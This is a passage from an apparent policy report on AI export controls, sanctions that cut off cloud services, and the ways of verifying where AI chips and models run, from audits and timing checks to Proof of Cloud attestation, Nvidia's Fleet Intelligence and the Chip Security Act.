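Unlike the American order of June, the Chinese draft mainly covers copies of models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A French doctor could keep sending questions to a server in China, but a French operator that wanted to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own machines would need the developer to get a licence. The server's location therefore affects access, and the draft puts customers who want to keep their data in their own country at a disadvantage.

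The draft would exempt models that developers have already published and simplify the procedure for later open releases. It was not yet in force in late October, but companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

### Sanctions against a person or a company

An export control usually restricts who may have a particular technology. A sanction restricts many kinds of dealings with a named person or organisation, so it can affect email and storage as easily as the newest AI model. Two disputes over Microsoft's services in 2025 show how this works.

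In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft acknowledged, however, that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that ended with Khan being disconnected.

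These statements are compatible, since one person can lose an email account while the institution keeps its service. Microsoft's wording doesn't make clear whether the company or the court closed Khan's account. Either way, the sanction applied to Khan personally, and moving his mailbox to a Dutch data centre would not have changed that. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

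In the other case, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by Russia's state oil company Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, including email. Nayara complained to the Delhi High Court that it had lost access to its own data and to software it had paid for. It argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the EU's rules.

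Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. It said it was committed to supporting customers in India and was in talks with the EU about continuing service to Nayara. It did not publish a legal explanation for suspending or restoring the services, so it is hard to tell whether the suspension was necessary, though the quick reversal suggests it was avoidable.

Providers in doubt are likely to cut off more access than the law requires, because continuing to serve a sanctioned customer risks large penalties, while a needless suspension mostly harms the customer. Anthropic was in a similar position in June, when breaking the order could have harmed it far more than disappointing its users for two weeks.

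### Speed, notice and narrower orders

Governments need to be able to act quickly. If a model can help people attack hospitals or power grids, every extra day of access may do harm, and nobody can take back an answer an attacker has received. The developer has a commercial reason to keep selling and may misjudge its own product. Officials may also hold secret evidence they cannot safely explain in a public letter. Export controls were one of the few tools available in June that worked within hours.

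But the order's breadth also harmed security. The think tank CEPA argues that it hurt cyber defenders, who lost a tool for finding flaws while attackers could turn to other models. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* adds that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers, even to inferior ones. Over time, that would leave the United States with fewer users it can protect or cut off.

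Rasser proposes several levels of response to replace the choice between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. A narrow weakness would call for a fix and monitoring, a more serious one would call for restricted access, and only an acute threat would call for an emergency order. The government would have 72 hours to check a claim before imposing temporary measures, and 30 days to give written reasons. If it missed the deadline, the order would lapse. A company could also challenge the order in court.

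The time limit and written reasons seem clearly right, since they add little work and would have forced officials to test Amazon's report against other models. The case for advance notice is less clear. Attackers who learn that a dangerous model will go offline in three days have a reason to use it quickly, so a government facing an acute threat can reasonably refuse to give notice. It has much less reason to refuse when the weakness is narrow and other models share it.

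Narrower orders would probably help most. When BIS approved named organisations on 26 June, the approval also covered their foreign employees, so Anthropic did not have to check anyone's nationality. The department could have done this on 12 June for Mythos, which had only a small group of known users. A similar list for Fable could have included hospitals and other institutions with business accounts, including those in allied countries. That would not have helped members of the public, but it would have kept the model available where an interruption does the most harm.

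The June order probably did limited harm. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals can have depended on it, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Legion LegalTech told the court that losing Fable threatened its business, but building a product around one new model is an unusual risk. The same order would do much more harm if it applied to a model that doctors had used for a year.

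Customers can prepare for losing access to a model. A law firm's advice in National Law Review (2026) starts with finding every program that calls the affected model, including tools that switch automatically to the newest version. A hospital could keep a second model ready and test it beforehand on the hospital's own questions. If both models are American, one agency could withdraw them on the same day, so a backup outside that agency's control is more valuable for more important tasks. The hospital should also keep a copy of its retrieval store with someone other than the model's supplier. Otherwise, like Nayara, it could have a replacement service ready but no way to reach its own documents.

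## How to check where a model runs

A Canadian hospital that has paid for processing in Ireland cannot tell from the model's output where the model runs. Regulators have the same difficulty, as the Irish inquiry into TikTok showed.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how likely the party stating the location is to lie. A large cloud provider is more likely to make a mistake about a region than to lie to a hospital about it, but chip smugglers will certainly lie. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

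### Promises, inspections and logs

| Evidence | What it can show | Whom the customer has to trust | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | What the provider promised and what it owes for a breach | The provider | Whether a breach has happened |
| Audit or inspection | Which machines were in a building on a certain day | The auditor | Other days and unchecked machines |
| Provider's logs | Which region handled a request | The provider | Which physical machine did the work |
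| Signed hardware statement | That a genuine chip is running certain software | The chipmaker | Which building the chip is in |
| Timing | That whatever replied is within a certain distance | Whoever runs the clock | Exact position |

A contract gives the provider a reason to be careful, but the hospital can claim damages only if it discovers that the provider sent patients' notes to the wrong country.

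An inspector can find out by looking. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, rates physical inspection as possible now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors also usually check only a sample. Suppose ten of a data centre's 1,000 servers have gone missing and an inspector picks 50 at random to look for. The chance of noticing is about

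1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

Announced inspections are a weak check on where a model runs, because a dishonest operator can prepare for them. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites. Most cloud customers can't inspect anything themselves and rely on an auditor's certificate, which may cover the provider's general procedures but not the machine that handled their request.

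Logs cover every day, but they come from the company being checked. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a companion review of controls on running models, points out that the big sellers' regional records show where a request was admitted and routed but do not measure where the chip was.

This may be enough for an ordinary hospital. Its most likely problem is that a developer picks a global endpoint by accident, and an accurate log will show that the same day. An export control agency needs a check that still works when the person holding the chip wants to deceive the agency.

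### What a fast reply proves

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply has to come from somewhere near. If a server answers a message after *t* seconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, and the server can be no further away than

speed × *t* / 2.

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore comes from within

300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km.

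Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which reduces the limit from about 1,500 km to about 1,000 km. The lower limit is more realistic for ordinary internet traffic, but the higher one is safer as proof because radio links can carry signals at nearly the speed of light.

A fast reply shows that a server is nearby, because its operator cannot remove the time the signal needs to travel. A slow reply proves very little, since even a nearby server may take 80 milliseconds if it is busy, the network is congested, the route makes a detour or the operator adds a delay on purpose. Timing can therefore confirm that a machine is near Dublin, but it can show that the machine is far from Beijing only by showing that it is near somewhere else.

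The computer that does the timing also has to be close to the machine. If the Canadian hospital times its Irish server from Toronto and gets a reply in 75 milliseconds, the server could be up to 7,500 km away, given the speed of signals in fibre. Dublin is within that distance, but so are Frankfurt and Virginia. Practical schemes therefore do the timing from landmark servers, which are computers in known places.

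Even a very good measurement may not settle a legal question, because it only places the server within a circle, which can cross a border. If a landmark in Dublin gets a reply from a server in one millisecond, the server is within 150 km at the speed of light, or 100 km through fibre. Newry is about 90 km from Dublin and Belfast about 140 km, and both are in the United Kingdom, outside the EU.

A second landmark can narrow down the location. Suppose one in Cork gets a reply in 2.5 milliseconds. If the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, the server is within 250 km of Cork, which rules out Newry, about 290 km away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, however, the radius is 375 km, which still includes both Newry and Belfast. Timing is therefore much better for distinguishing distant places, such as Ireland and India, than nearby ones, such as Dublin and Newry.

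The check must also confirm which device replied, because a cheap computer in Dublin could answer the landmark promptly while the model ran on another continent. The landmark therefore sends a fresh random number, and the chip has to sign it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number rules out a recorded answer, and the signature rules out a different device as long as the key is still secret. The physical attacks of 2025 showed that the key's secrecy is not guaranteed.

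This kind of check looks cheap. A study by Brass and Aarne, which Ansari's hardware review cites, estimated that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

### Proof of Cloud

A chip's attestation report identifies the chip but not the building. If someone unplugs a server in a guarded data centre and starts it again in a garage, where they can attack the hardware freely, the report can be exactly the same.

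*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes to fill the gap with a second signature, from the cloud provider. Most of its researchers work at Flashbots, a blockchain company whose users often have no reason to trust whoever runs a server. The design relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the server that is separate from the main processor. In its stricter version, it works like this:

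1. The cloud provider signs a certificate for the TPM's identity key. This vouches that the TPM belongs to a machine in the provider's data centre.
2. When the server starts, the hardware takes fingerprints of the software that controls it and records them in the TPM.
3. A virtual TPM, a software version that serves the customer's protected virtual machine, creates its own signing key. The key works only if the server started with approved software, and the physical TPM signs a statement linking the key to itself.
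4. The protected virtual machine puts a fingerprint of that key into its own attestation report, which leads back to Intel.
5. The customer sends a random number and gets back two fresh statements, one from the virtual machine and one from the virtual TPM.
6. The customer's software checks that the signatures lead to Intel and to the cloud provider, that the key in the Intel report is the one that signed the other statement, and that both describe the same software.

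The last step stops someone from combining statements from two machines. For example, the owner of a server in a garage may have a genuine Intel report but no cloud certificate. If the owner adds a statement from a real cloud server, the key fingerprints should not match. Comparing only the software measurements would not be enough, because two servers with the same software produce the same measurements.

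In an ordinary cloud virtual machine, the provider both runs the virtual TPM and issues the certificates, so the result depends more on the provider's honesty and less on the hardware.

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and timed each part 500 times. Using the quicker measurements, they put the total at about 0.6 seconds, which would hardly matter if a hospital's software ran the check once at the start of a session. With the physical TPM and the slower of their two Intel set-ups, the total is nearly two seconds, which is still tolerable. The argument that the design is secure relies on a formal proof, which assumes that the attacker controls the server's software but cannot touch the hardware.

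A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is much too slow for timing checks, which need a chip that can answer almost instantly. The physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds to sign a statement, long enough for light to circle the Earth about four times.

Proof of Cloud reduces the number of parties a customer has to trust, but the customer still has to trust the cloud provider to issue certificates honestly, keep intruders out and not attack its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the provider would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain from an attack. This is persuasive when the provider acts on its own initiative, but less so when a government has secretly ordered it to help, since it may then have no choice.

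The customer also has to trust Intel, the maker of the TPM and the people who handled the server before it reached the data centre. The proof shows that a machine carries a certificate from a certain provider, but it does not measure the machine's position. If the provider moved the server to another country without replacing the certificate, the check could still succeed.

Rezabek and colleagues compared five cloud companies, and only Google offered everything the stricter version needs. AMD's processors lacked one of the required measurements. The prototype covered only the main processor, but chatbots run mostly on GPUs, so a hospital would also need its GPU's report tied to the same server.

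### Nvidia's tracking software

Because of export controls, chip location checks have moved from research papers into products. In late 2025, Nvidia demonstrated optional software that estimates which country a GPU is in. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, the software combines attestation data with the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers.

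Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is mainly a maintenance product. According to Nvidia's technical description from May 2026, a small program reports temperatures, faults and power use to an Nvidia cloud service and checks daily that nobody has tampered with the GPUs. The program's code is public. The description includes no location test. The signed integrity check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though the older H100 can run the rest of the software.

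On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is meant to let them show auditors from the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where. Dylan Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person.

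Nvidia gave no starting date and no precise method for checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties. The number of chips covered shows that many operators will install the software, but these are operators who are willing to cooperate.

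### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the text). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year, accepts a wider range of methods, including periodic audits at the customer's site, and leaves the choice of method to the department. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

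By 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law but had not passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the tracking requirements, which the chip industry had called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Two weeks later the company made its own tracking software mandatory for some customers, so it is now hard to argue that tracking cannot work at all.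 Nobody has published a convincing test of whether it works against a skilled smuggler.

Some of the bill's methods are much stronger than others. A chip that regularly signals its location is harder to hide than one whose owner signs a declaration once a year. It may also be cheaper to monitor; Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, found signalling to be the least expensive option. If the department settles for declarations and announced audits, the law will add paperwork but produce little evidence of where chips are.

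### How ready the methods are

Ansari's two reviews use the same four ratings: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), and speculative.

| Method | Review | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a data centre | April 2026 | Currently deployable |
| Locating a chip by timing, in software | April 2026 | Near-term |
| The same, built into tamper-resistant hardware | April 2026 | Requires R&D |
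| Recording which region served a request | September 2026 | Currently deployable |
| Restricting a model to certain regions | September 2026 | Currently deployable |
| Attesting that a model ran in protected hardware | September 2026 | Near-term |
| Certifying which model produced each answer | September 2026 | Requires R&D |
| Proving this mathematically, without revealing the weights | September 2026 | Requires R&D |

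The September review rates a method "currently deployable" if a major provider already sells the underlying technology, whether or not the method would catch a provider who cheats. No method in that review was adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has the resources to deceive inspectors. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater looked at seven of the 20 methods in September, agreed on five and rated the other two more cautiously.

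### A chip's location and everything else

Even with perfect proof that a particular GPU was in Dublin at noon, the Canadian hospital would not know whether that GPU was running the model it had paid for. The provider could have substituted a smaller, cheaper one. To rule this out, the hospital would need a signed statement covering the weights and the software, linked to the answer it received. Confidential computing could supply much of this, but the September review found that none of the four big sellers it examined offered such proof through the interfaces customers use to reach their models.

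Knowing where the GPU is would not tell the hospital where its data had gone. The GPU could stay in Dublin while another program copied the patient's notes to a log in Virginia. Restricting which systems the server can connect to makes this less likely, and network records can reveal some copying, but no measurement of the chip can prove that nobody made a copy.

The hospital also wouldn't know who could log in. An administrator in Seattle might have full access to the server, and a company in Beijing might be renting it. To find out, an auditor has to look at accounts, encryption keys and customer contracts. This is why the American rule on rented chips makes suppliers ask who their customers' customers are. A tracker could confirm that every chip was still in Malaysia even if they were all rented to a company the rule was meant to stop.

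Finally, a check made at noon would prove only what was true at noon. Regular checks shorten the time in which a change can go unnoticed, but software can still change between checks.

### Objections to location reporting

Operators have commercial reasons to object, because a record of where a company keeps its GPUs, how many it has and how busy they are would help its competitors. It might also help people who want to attack data centres, though the largest sites are hard to hide anyway.

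To enforce most location rules, a regulator may only need to know that a chip is in an approved country, not its address or workload. Rezabek and colleagues note that a cloud certificate can reveal the region and zone, so they suggest making the comparison inside the protected virtual machine and releasing only a yes or no. For a rule about countries, "yes" would have to mean an approved country, not just an approved cloud company. Publishing the tracking program's code also helps, because operators can see what it sends.

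In August 2025, Nvidia objected to a related idea on security grounds, arguing that its chips should have no "kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). This is a strong argument against remote shutdown but a much weaker one against location reports. A hacker who controls a kill switch can shut down a hospital's chatbot, which is worse than hiding a chip by forging its location report. The Chip Security Act would cover only locating chips, not disabling them.

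Location reporting could still become linked to remote shutdown. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could connect, so governments outside the United States have some reason to see location reporting as a first step. Ansari's April review describes remote shutdown as politically speculative because many states would not accept another government having that power. It mentions requiring several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

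Location reports alone also raise a question of sovereignty. If every GPU in Malaysia reports its location to an American company for American audits, the United States may know more about Malaysia's computing capacity than Malaysia does. A fairer arrangement would let the host country run some of the landmark servers and see the same results. Malaysia might want this because its regulators also need to know whether hospitals' data stay in the country. American officials would then have to trust servers they do not control, so they would probably want some of their own nearby.

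Location checks mostly inconvenience honest operators. If 100,000 GPUs were each checked daily and 0.1% of the checks failed by accident, operators would face 100 false alarms a day. A failed check should therefore lead to a question and then perhaps a visit, not an automatic penalty. The same applies when a chip stops reporting, since it may have been smuggled or may just be broken. A server that a hospital keeps offline to protect patients' notes can't send reports at all, so the best check available is probably for an inspector to visit and compare serial numbers against a list.
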